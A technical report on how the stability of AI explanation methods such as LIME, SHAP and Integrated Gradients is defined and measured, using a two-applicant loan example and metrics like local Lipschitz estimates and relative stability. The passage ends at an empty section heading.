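# Measuring the Reliability of AI Explanations: Consistency Across Similar Inputs and Why User Studies Seldom Test It

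## What a reliable explanation is

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. A neural network may hold millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it refused a loan or marked a scan as suspicious. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which take a model and one of its outputs and produce reasons a person can follow. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found 362 publications that propose ways to measure the quality of explanations without human participants. One aspect of quality is reliability, which in its simplest form means that similar inputs get similar reasons.

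### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. In a loan application, the parts are entries such as income, debt and years in the current job. Two attribution methods recur throughout the research. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights are the explanation. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) classes both methods as model-agnostic, meaning they query the model without needing access to its inner workings.

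For images, an attribution is usually a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions that most influenced the decision. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes this map from the activity of the network's internal units and from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes.

Other explanations contain no scores. A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output, for instance "refuse if debt exceeds half of yearly income". A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have altered the output, for instance "with 3,000 less debt, the applicant would have got the loan". Written reasons are sentences in ordinary language, which the model may write with its answer or a separate language model may write afterwards. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude sentences that only use a template to put an attribution into words, arguing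 that evaluators should assess the underlying attribution instead.

Attributions are the most common type of explanation in practice, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reviews 82 user studies (research in which people use or judge a system and its explanations). Participants saw feature importance in 58 of them, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. SHAP was the most common single method.

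### Two loan applicants

Suppose two people apply to the same bank for the same loan. One earns 40,000 a year and the other 40,800. Their applications are otherwise identical, including their debts, their savings and the eighteen months they have spent in their current jobs. The bank's model rejects both. The bank tells the first applicant that existing debt counted most against the application, and tells the second that the main problem was the short time in the job.

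Each letter looks sensible on its own. The problem appears only when the two applicants compare letters, because they have the same debt and the same job history. If the first application was rejected because of debt, it is hard to see why debt mattered so little in the second.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles with user studies, defines reliability as the consistency and stability of a system's explanations across similar inputs. The survey classes reliability as an intrinsic property, one that explanations have in their own right, and lists it separately from accuracy and fidelity, and from trust.

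Their definition combines stability and consistency. Stability means that a small change in the input brings only a small change in the explanation, and the explanations in the two letters are not stable. Consistency means that explanations of different cases do not contradict each other about how the model decides. Suppose the bank tells one person that it refuses everybody with less than two years in a job, then grants a loan to somebody with one year and explains that job history plays no part in its decisions. These explanations contradict each other however different the two applicants are.

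### Four comparisons

Researchers who ask whether explanations "stay the same" may be comparing different things, and a method can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

The simplest check is to explain the same input twice. If a bank clerk requests the explanation for the first applicant again and gets a different one, the method lacks repeatability. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a separate quality and measures it by running a method several times on one input. It matters mostly for methods that involve chance, such as LIME, which uses randomly altered copies of the input. Poor repeatability also makes every other comparison harder to interpret, because a difference between two applicants' letters may come only from chance variation between runs.

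A stability test compares the explanations of two similar inputs, and the rest of this report is about that comparison. A method with no random element will always pass the repeatability check but may still give the two applicants different reasons.

A bank may also retrain its model on new data and explain the first application again. Experts disagree about whether the explanation should then stay the same. Nauta and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), include a requirement that two models with the same outputs for all inputs should get the same explanations, at least from methods that see only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this as a general requirement because two models can reach the same prediction by different internal reasoning. Their objection is reasonable in the loan case, since the retrained model may reach its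 decision for a different reason, and an accurate explanation would then change.

Finally, the bank could keep the model and the application and switch from LIME to SHAP. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2022), who show that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model and input. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a method, but it doesn't show whether either method, used alone, would give the two applicants similar explanations.

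Comparing explanations across similar inputs depends on what counts as similar. In an early statement of the idea, Montavon and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that if two data points are nearly equivalent, the explanations of their predictions should be nearly equivalent too. To illustrate this, they moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across a network's field of view and watched how the explanations from several methods changed. Only deep Taylor LRP gave reasonably continuous explanations.

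Nauta and colleagues add the condition that the model should respond almost identically to the two inputs. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024) also requires similar confidence, and it requires similar explanations for inputs that are similar in meaning rather than in raw data. Meaning matters for images because two photographs of one face in different light can differ in almost every pixel. Confidence matters for the loan applicants because two refusals look identical from outside, even if one applicant barely missed the threshold and the other missed it by a wide margin.

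### Generalising from one explanation to the next case

Most explanations concern a single decision. In the healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 69 of the 82 studies used only explanations of individual predictions, 4 used only explanations of the model as a whole, and 9 used both. But people also use explanations of single decisions to infer how the model will treat other cases. A loan officer who reads that an application was rejected because of debt will expect similar applications to be rejected for the same reason, and may advise a customer to pay off some debt before applying. This inference is reliable only if the explanation would have been much the same for a slightly different person; otherwise, the officer has learned only about the original application.

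Dai and colleagues imagine a cautious user who requests the explanation of one case several times and relies on it only if the versions agree. This catches poor repeatability, but it doesn't help the loan officer, whose next customer is a different person. It may even give false comfort if the method has no random element, because the versions will then always agree. The officer would have to change the form slightly and request another explanation.

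### What reliability is not

People most easily confuse reliability with faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and neither property guarantees the other. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an explanation that names the same concept whatever the input, which is stable but very unlikely to be correct. The same would be true of a bank's explanations if every letter put debt first. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) lists separability as a further property because giving similar cases similar explanations does not ensure that different cases get different ones.

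Explanations for similar applicants can also differ and both be true. Suppose the bank's model relies mainly on debt for incomes below 40,500 and mainly on job history for incomes above it. The two applicants fall on either side of that cut-off, so their letters give different reasons, and both letters are accurate. Akhtar points out more generally that measures of stability assume a smooth model, one whose behaviour changes gradually, and can mislead when the model isn't smooth.

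Dai and colleagues argue that stability matters because, if similar points receive differing explanations, it is not credible that all of those explanations are correct. The argument is strong when the model itself treats the points alike, and they note that other researchers have observed unstable explanations in that situation. If nobody has checked whether the model treats the points alike, differing explanations are only a reason for suspicion.

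Reliability also differs from the model's accuracy. Whether a bank's model predicts repayment well or poorly, its explanations may be steady or erratic from one applicant to the next. Nauta and colleagues make the same distinction for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model, regardless of how often the model is right. But Dembinsky and colleagues point out that users who see an unexpected explanation cannot tell with confidence whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

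In psychology and survey research, "reliability" instead describes the questionnaire. A reliable scale gives about the same score when the same person answers it again and nothing relevant has changed. A user study can therefore report a highly reliable scale for trust or satisfaction without examining the reliability of any explanation.

### The names in use

A search for research on stability needs several terms. Akhtar finds that authors agree on the idea but name it differently: Montavon and colleagues call it continuity, Yeh and colleagues sensitivity, and Dasgupta and colleagues consistency. Dembinsky and colleagues add robustness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's term, but choose continuity to avoid confusion with the robustness of models. In 2023, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguished continuity, a property of the explanation method, from representativeness, which concerns whether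 an explanation is unique to one case or holds for several. Their 2025 review merged the two under the name representativeness to reflect how user studies treat them.

Papers also use the same word for different ideas. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) uses stability in a much broader sense, requiring comparable explanations for all inputs of one class. By that standard, every refused applicant, rich or poor, would need a similar letter. Nauta and colleagues use coherence to mean agreement with what people already know and believe. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, adopts their list of properties but assesses coherence by whether different explanation methods agree.

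| Name in the literature | Who uses it | Meaning there | Term used below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Montavon and colleagues; Nauta and colleagues; Dembinsky and colleagues | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Stability |
| Sensitivity | Yeh and colleagues, according to Akhtar | How far explanations of neighbouring inputs can differ | Stability (its opposite) |
| Robustness | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, according to Dembinsky and colleagues | Explanations withstand slight changes in the input | Stability |
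| Representativeness | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) | Similar but distinct cases get similar explanations | Stability |
| Consistency | Dasgupta and colleagues, according to Akhtar | Similar inputs probably get similar explanations | Stability |
| Consistency | Nauta and colleagues; Dai and colleagues; Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues (2023) | The same input gets the same explanation each time | Repeatability |
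| Stability | *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | All inputs of one class get comparable explanations | None; broader than stability |
| Coherence | *EXCODER* | Different explanation methods agree | None; a comparison of methods |

This report uses each term as the last column defines it, even when an author uses a different word. Consistency means only that explanations of different cases do not contradict each other, and reliability covers both stability and consistency. Perceived reliability is how consistent or predictable participants judge the explanations to be, which may not match how consistent or predictable they are. A similar pair is two inputs that differ little and whose explanations a researcher compares, such as the two loan applicants.

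## How stability is calculated

Researchers calculate a stability score from inputs and their explanations, without study participants. Many such scores exist, but the procedure is nearly always the same.

The researcher picks an input, such as one loan application, and decides which other inputs count as its neighbours, usually all those within a small distance called the radius. The researcher then samples some of these neighbours, often by adding a little random noise to copies of the original. After running the explanation method on the original and each sampled neighbour, the researcher measures how far each neighbour's explanation is from the original's and takes the largest or average distance. The researcher repeats this for a hundred or so inputs to estimate how stable the method is on one model and one dataset.

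Feature attributions suit the procedure because they are lists of numbers, and the distance between two lists is easy to calculate. Counterfactuals also work because they are possible inputs, so the distance between two of them can be calculated like the distance between any two inputs. Rules and written reasons need a different measure.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

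$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $N(x)$ is its neighbourhood, $x'$ is a neighbour and $E(x)$ is the explanation of $x$. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this is stricter than continuity, because a function without jumps can still be extremely steep.

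The two loan applicants can illustrate the calculation, using only income and debt, in units of 40,000, to keep the sums short. The first applicant is (1.00, 0.50), and the second, who earns 2% more, is (1.02, 0.50). Suppose method A explains the first refusal with (0.40, −0.30), meaning that income counted 0.40 in the applicant's favour and debt counted 0.30 against. It explains the second refusal with (0.10, −0.55). The explanations differ by 0.30 on income and 0.25 on debt, so the distance between them is about 0.39. Dividing this by 0.02, the distance between the inputs, gives about 19.5.

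Method B also gives (0.40, −0.30) for the first applicant, and it gives (0.39, −0.31) for the second. The distance between these explanations is about 0.014, and the ratio is about 0.7.

Neither figure means much on its own, because each depends on the units of the inputs. If the bank entered income and debt in thousands, the inputs would be 0.8 apart instead of 0.02, and method A's ratio would drop from 19.5 to about 0.5 even though the explanations stayed the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no value is ideal for every purpose and use the estimate only to compare methods.

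Finding the maximum is also hard, because a neighbourhood contains endless inputs and each explanation takes time to compute. They used a search that picks each new neighbour based on earlier results, with 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A search of that size can miss the worst neighbour, so the estimate may be too low. For categorical data, where adding a little noise makes no sense, they took neighbours from real cases in the test set.

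Experiments from 2018 set the pattern for later work, though they are now mainly of historical interest. On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, slight noise barely altered the classifier's confidence but changed the explanations, with the largest changes for LIME and for occlusion, which hides parts of an image and records the effect. In one test on photographs from the large ImageNet collection, the network recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308 before a nearly invisible change and 0.7307 after it, yet the two saliency maps looked very different. Overall, methods that query the model with altered inputs were less stable than methods that use gradients.

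### Maximum and average sensitivity

The ratio can grow without limit. Suppose method A gives the explanation (0.40, −0.30) to everyone with an income below 1.01 and (0.10, −0.55) to everyone above. For an applicant at 1.009, a neighbour just above the cutoff is only about 0.001 away, and the ratio is about 390. Moving the applicant closer to the cutoff increases the ratio, although the two explanations stay the same.

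This happens in real networks. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, note that the ratio may have no upper bound for gradient explanations of networks with ReLU units, a very common component. They therefore dropped the division and kept only the largest change within a radius $r$:

$$\text{MaxSens}(x, r) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert$$

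Method A's maximum sensitivity around the first applicant is 0.39 once the neighbourhood's radius exceeds 1.01, and it stays at 0.39 however close an applicant is to the line. Maximum sensitivity is finite whenever attributions are bounded, and random sampling gives a usable estimate of it. It never exceeds the local Lipschitz value times the radius.

A maximum still depends on a single neighbour. If an explanation is steady everywhere except at a few isolated points, those points decide the score. Bhatt and colleagues (2020) proposed the average change instead, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the formulas in use:

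$$\text{AvgSens}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert$$

$\mathbb{E}_{x'}$ means the average over randomly drawn neighbours. If neighbours of the first applicant have incomes spread evenly from 0.98 to 1.02, a quarter of them lie above method A's line, and the average change is about 0.10, compared with a maximum of 0.39. The average describes the typical applicant better, but the maximum is more useful to somebody worried about manipulation, since an attacker will deliberately look for the neighbour that produces the largest change.

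### Relative stability

Both kinds of sensitivity depend on the size of the attributions. A method that reports everything in numbers ten times as large will look ten times less stable. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, replaced absolute changes with percentage changes so that methods with different scales become comparable. Their relative input stability is

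$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \frac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left( \left\lVert \frac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert, \epsilon \right)}$$

The divisions inside the bars are done separately for each feature, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The calculation includes only neighbours with the same predicted class as the original input. A high value means low stability, despite the name.

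For the two applicants, method A's attribution for income changes by 75% and its attribution for debt by 83%. The vector of these two changes has a length of 1.12. Dividing that by the 2% difference between the inputs gives a relative input stability of about 56. Method B's attributions change by 2.5% and 3.3%, so its relative input stability is about 2.1. Entering income and debt in thousands no longer changes either result.

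Agarwal and colleagues had a further complaint about the original ratio, which assumes that the model treats similar inputs alike. They trained a small network on artificial data and found neighbours that received the same class as the original while the network's internal activity looked like that of the opposite class. If a model reaches the same answer by a different route, they argue, the explanation should change. So they kept the top of the fraction and replaced the bottom:

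$$\text{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \frac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left( \left\lVert \frac{R(x) - R(x')}{R(x)} \right\rVert, \epsilon \right)} \qquad \text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \frac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left( \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert, \epsilon \right)}$$

Relative representation stability (RRS) uses $R(x)$, the activity of the network's internal units. Relative output stability (ROS) uses $h(x)$, the model's raw score before it becomes a decision, so researchers can use it when they cannot look inside the model. If the bank model's raw score differs by 0.01 between the two applicants, method A's ROS is about 112. If the score differs by 0.5, ROS falls to about 2.2, since much of the change in the explanation may reflect the model.

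These measures were tested on three datasets: 1,000 clients of a German bank, 18,876 US defendants released on bail, and 48,842 people whose income the models classified. For each dataset, the tests used a logistic regression and a small neural network trained on that data, with 100 test cases and 50 generated neighbours per case. Six explanation methods were compared with a control that assigned importance at random. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the representation and output measures, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average.

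Agarwal and colleagues also proved that relative input stability cannot exceed relative representation stability multiplied by a constant, which depends on how sharply the output of the network's first layer changes with its input. This limit was on average 233% above the measured values, so it gives only a rough guarantee, although they call it tight.

These measures are still standard. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) uses maximum sensitivity, the local Lipschitz value and relative input stability to evaluate a new attribution method on six network architectures.

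### Overlap of the top-ranked features

A rejected applicant rarely sees a list of attributions and instead receives a letter with one or two main reasons. The distance between attributions can be a poor guide to whether those reasons change. For example, if an explanation changes from (0.31, −0.30) to (0.30, −0.31), the distance is 0.014, the same as for method B, but the attribution largest in magnitude changes from income to debt.

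Overlap measures compare only the top of the list. If $T_k$ stands for the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, then

$$\text{Overlap}_k = \frac{\lvert T_k(x) \cap T_k(x') \rvert}{k}$$

which is the share of top features that the two explanations have in common. Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, applies this formula to a different pair of lists, the features that most affect a prediction and the features that most affect its explanation, but it works equally well for the explanations of two neighbours. With $k = 1$, method A scores 0 and method B scores 1. With $k = 2$ every method scores 1, because the example has only two features, so $k$ should be well below their total number.

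*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) similarly defines sensitivity for sets of features. A method scores zero, the best value, if it picks the same set of relevant features throughout the neighbourhood. On MNIST, with the top 20% of pixels as the set and a radius of 0.1, Expected Gradients was the most stable method. It is related to Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one.

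| Measure, for the two loan applicants | Method A | Method B | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of distances (local Lipschitz) | 19.5 | 0.7 | Low |
| Change in explanation (sensitivity) | 0.39 | 0.014 | Low |
| Relative input stability | 56 | 2.1 | Low |
| Overlap of the top feature | 0 | 1 | High |

"Overlap" can also refer to the ranges of different features' importance across runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs a method repeatedly and checks how much these ranges overlap. In this case, low overlap is good because it means the order of the features does not depend on chance. This is closer to what this report calls repeatability.

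### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, set out to cover more than noise in the input. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) starts from drift, written $\Delta$, which is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after some small, realistic change. The index converts drift into a number between 0 and 1:

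$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

A value of 1 means no drift. For the two loan applicants alone, method A gets 0.72 and method B gets 0.99. Method A's score seems fairly high given that it switched the main reason from income to debt.

The four parts used in the main experiments apply this formula to different changes:

- ERI-S adds small random noise to the input, and is the part that measures stability as defined here.
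- ERI-R tests redundancy. If a dataset lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, merging the two columns should leave the explanation essentially the same.
- ERI-M compares explanations from successive versions of a model during training, or from models trained with different random starting points.
- ERI-T compares explanations at neighbouring moments in a sequence, such as consecutive hours of electricity demand.

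Sengupta and colleagues also define ERI-D, for shifts in the population the inputs come from, but leave it out of their main experiments. ERI-M depends on the disputed requirement that explanations stay the same after retraining. Users can average the parts of the index into one number, but then they can't tell which kind of change caused a low score.

The experiments cover eight methods in four domains: electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG), human movement measured by phone sensors, electricity demand in Norway, and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives drift, so lower values are better.

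| Domain | Part | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | DeepLIFT | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Noise (S) | 0.997 | 0.949 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 7.066 |
| EEG | Redundancy (R) | 0.971 | 0.914 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 7.091 |
| EEG | Time (T) | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.475 | 0.004 |
| EEG | Model (M) | 0.682 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.832 | 0.602 |
| Movement | Noise (S) | 0.997 | 0.755 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 32.556 |
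| Movement | Redundancy (R) | 0.996 | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 31.790 |
| Movement | Time (T) | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.418 | 0.002 |
| Movement | Model (M) | 0.323 | −0.289 | 0.782 | 0.833 | 0.431 |
| Electricity | Noise (S) | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 6.356 |
| Electricity | Redundancy (R) | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 5.649 |
| Electricity | Time (T) | 0.949 | 0.875 | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.006 |
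| Electricity | Model (M) | 0.931 | 0.559 | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.444 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, and permutation importance shuffles one feature at a time. The other three methods don't add usable comparisons. MCIR, which accounts for dependence between features, has zero drift everywhere by construction. For mutual information and HSIC, two measures of statistical association, the paper reports normalised scores of 1.0 instead of drift.

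Random explanations score far worse than all the others on the noise and redundancy parts, as they should, but the real methods differ little from one another. Most have a drift near 1, or an index of about 0.5. SHAP does somewhat better, especially on the movement data.

The results for time are harder to accept. Random explanations have the lowest drift of the five methods in all three domains, which gives them an ERI-T above 0.99. They also score better than every real method on model updates for EEG and electricity. Sengupta and colleagues present the extreme instability of random explanations as confirmation that the index detects unreliability, but their figures support this only for noise and redundancy. SHAP's drift of −0.289 must also be an error or follow some other definition, because an average of distances cannot be negative.

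The paper reports its CIFAR-10 image results separately, arguing that drift in images is not comparable with drift in tables or time series. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 for noise, 0.81 for redundancy and 0.99 for model updates, compared with about 0.5 for noise in the other three domains. A fixed pass mark for the index would therefore make little sense.

They suggest using the index to choose between versions of a model that predict about equally well. In a trial on simulated electricity data, using the index led to the same choice as the usual method of picking the version with the lowest error, so the trial showed no harm but couldn't show a benefit.

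### Explanations that never change

A bank that sent everyone the same explanation would get a perfect score on every measure of change described so far, because the distance between any two explanations would be zero. Dividing that distance by the change in the input, the model's output or its internal activity would still give zero.

Researchers noticed early that a constant explanation gets the best possible stability score. Yeh and colleagues state this for sensitivity, and Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, state it for the local Lipschitz estimate. Sengupta and colleagues demonstrated it by using explanations to select the most important features, training a simple model on those features alone, and measuring how much of the variation in the outcome it could predict. With a constant explanation, temporal reliability was a perfect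 1.00, but the model predicted none of the variation. With gradients multiplied by the input, temporal reliability was only 0.21, and the model accounted for 87% of the variation.

The usual reply is that nobody should read stability without faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues supply a matching measure, infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{I} \left[ \left( I \cdot E(x) - \left( f(x) - f(x - I) \right) \right)^2 \right]$$

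Here $f$ is the model's score and $I$ is a substantial change to the input. The term $I \cdot E(x)$ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds the results. This sum is the change in score that the explanation implies, and the formula compares it with the real change. Suppose the bank's score near the first applicant is 0.40 times income minus 0.30 times debt. If income drops by 0.50, the score falls by 0.20. Method A's explanation for this applicant, (0.40, −0.30), implies the same fall, so the error is zero. A constant explanation of (0, −1), which gives weight only to debt, implies no fall, so the squared error is 0.04.

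Explanations can be both stable and faithful. Yeh and colleagues proved that averaging explanations over nearby inputs never raises maximum sensitivity above its local average, and that under certain conditions it also lowers infidelity. They tested this on three image datasets, using SmoothGrad to average the explanations. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Dataset | Explanation | Sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
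|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 0.56, 0.28 | 2.38, 1.89 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.47, 0.26 | 1.88, 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08, 0.90 | 16.03, 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.93, 0.48 | 0.24, 0.23 |

Smoothing helped or did no harm in every row, though the gain in faithfulness on ImageNet was tiny. In the same experiment, an explanation designed to minimise infidelity had by far the best infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, but the worst sensitivity, 1.33. Choosing between it and smoothed Integrated Gradients requires deciding whether faithfulness or stability matters more, which can't be determined from either formula.

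Yeh and colleagues also tested infidelity with 16 people, who used explanations to work out whether a model relied on a picture or its caption. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that had the lowest infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with three others. Nobody had to compare explanations of similar inputs, so the test provides no evidence about stability.

Subhash and colleagues recommend making explanations as stable as possible while keeping faithfulness above a minimum. Without that minimum, a strict limit on the local Lipschitz value would suppress changes in the explanation even when a small change in the input alters the prediction. Tan uses a single score to measure whether predictions and explanations respond to the same features. A method scores worse if its explanation stays the same when the prediction changes.

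The opposite mistake is to blame an explanation method for changes that come from the model. Laugel and colleagues point out that the counterfactuals for two similar inputs can differ because the inputs lie near different parts of the model's decision boundary. They conclude that stability still lacks a proper definition.

Later measures try to separate changes caused by the explanation method from changes caused by the model. Relative representation stability and relative output stability divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation or output. Local Surrogate Stability, which Xu-Darme and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a worse score only if an explanation changes while the model's behaviour does not. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses it to evaluate explanations of image models, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) offers another measure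 with the same aim. How much to correct for changes in the model depends on who is reading the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an engineer looking for faults may want an explanation to show the model's erratic behaviour, while someone trying to understand the subject the model describes needs explanations at least as stable as the model, and perhaps more stable.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

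Even with the same formula, changing the radius can change which method looks more stable. Method A switches explanations at an income of 1.01, while method B's explanation changes a little with every step. For the first applicant, whose income is 1.00, a radius of 0.005 doesn't reach the switch, so method A's maximum sensitivity is zero and method B's is 0.004, which makes A look more stable. With a radius of 0.02, the values are 0.39 for A and 0.014 for B, so B looks much more stable.

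*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) also describes the method of generating neighbours as highly influential for the score. Random noise can produce applicants who could not exist, for instance with a higher yearly income but the same monthly pay. The model was not trained on such cases, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real customers. Agarwal and colleagues redrew yes-or-no features from a distribution that gives "yes" only 3% of the time, partly to reduce this risk. Taking neighbours from real data avoids impossible cases, but sparse data may contain no close neighbours.

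The strongest evidence that the formula itself matters comes from Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They ranked 17 methods by six stability measures, on several datasets and network architectures. These are the ranks of six of the methods on images, where 1 is the most stable:

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Maximum sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation |
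|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first among the 17 methods on two measures and in the bottom half on the other four. A researcher could therefore cite a published measure either to recommend it or to advise against it. The evidence against LIME is more consistent, since it ranks last or next to last on five of the six measures.

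Part of the split may arise because relative input stability uses percentage changes. Suppose method C's attributions are (0.40, 0.001) for the first loan applicant and (0.40, 0.011) for the second. They barely differ, so the ratio of distances is 0.5, much better than method A's 19.5. But the attribution for debt is 1,000% larger for the second applicant, so relative input stability is 500, much worse than method A's 56. This effect could be common in heatmaps, where many pixels have attributions close to zero.

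Changing only the distance measure can matter less. Sengupta and colleagues recalculated their index with three different distance measures and found that the methods ranked in nearly the same order each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. But they kept the rest of the procedure fixed, averaging the same way each time and never dividing by the change in the input.

Findings about smoothing also vary between studies. It made explanations more stable in experiments by Yeh and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, but Klein and colleagues found no substantial improvement. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) adapted relative input stability to explanations of a model's uncertainty, used it alongside seven other quality measures, and concluded that no single measure was sufficient.

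Klein and colleagues recommend calculating many measures and reporting both the average rank and the spread. Expected Gradients has the best average rank on images, 4.2 compared with 8.3 for Integrated Gradients. But three of the six measures are versions of relative stability with the same numerator, so they are far from independent. Counting them as one measure changes the averages to about 5.8 and 6.7, which removes most of the lead.

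## Why similar inputs get different explanations

A poor stability score doesn't identify the cause. If the two loan applicants receive different reasons, the bank's model may treat their applications differently, or the explanation method may have introduced the difference by chance or through one of its settings.

### Random sampling

LIME fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the application. Each run draws new copies, so the simple model's weights change. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most common criticism of LIME and notes that separate runs can give conflicting results.

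Explanation methods that involve chance also make separate random draws for two similar applications. *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations* (Gawantka, Just and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison in which one feature changed by about 1%. The researchers expected the new attribution for income to stay between 99% and 101% of the old one. LIME's results were widely scattered, with several outliers well beyond that range. All three methods compared (LIME, SHAP and CIU) involve chance, so the test couldn't separate random variation from the effect of the changed feature.

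SHAP's results depend partly on chance because the exact calculation takes too long. Calculating one feature's Shapley value requires the model's output with and without that feature for every combination of the other features, or 32,768 combinations for a model with 16 features. When there are many combinations, common versions of SHAP therefore use only a sample of them. They also have to "remove" features, usually by filling in values from a background sample of other people. A different background sample gives different attributions.

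Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the input fixed and ran SHAP five times, with 100 background cases each time. For one German loan applicant, the model predicted a 0.94 probability of bad credit risk. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. Across the five runs, existing credit lines ranked from second to eleventh.

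That applicant was an extreme case. In the German data, which cover 988 people, the top feature differed in only 4.4% of comparisons between two runs. It differed in 42.9% of comparisons when the same type of neural network was used on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. The attributions changed only slightly, so a score based on distance would have missed most of the changes in the top feature.

If the bank uses the same background sample for both applicants, their letters will differ less, but both will still depend on which sample the bank happened to draw.

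### Sharp bends in the model

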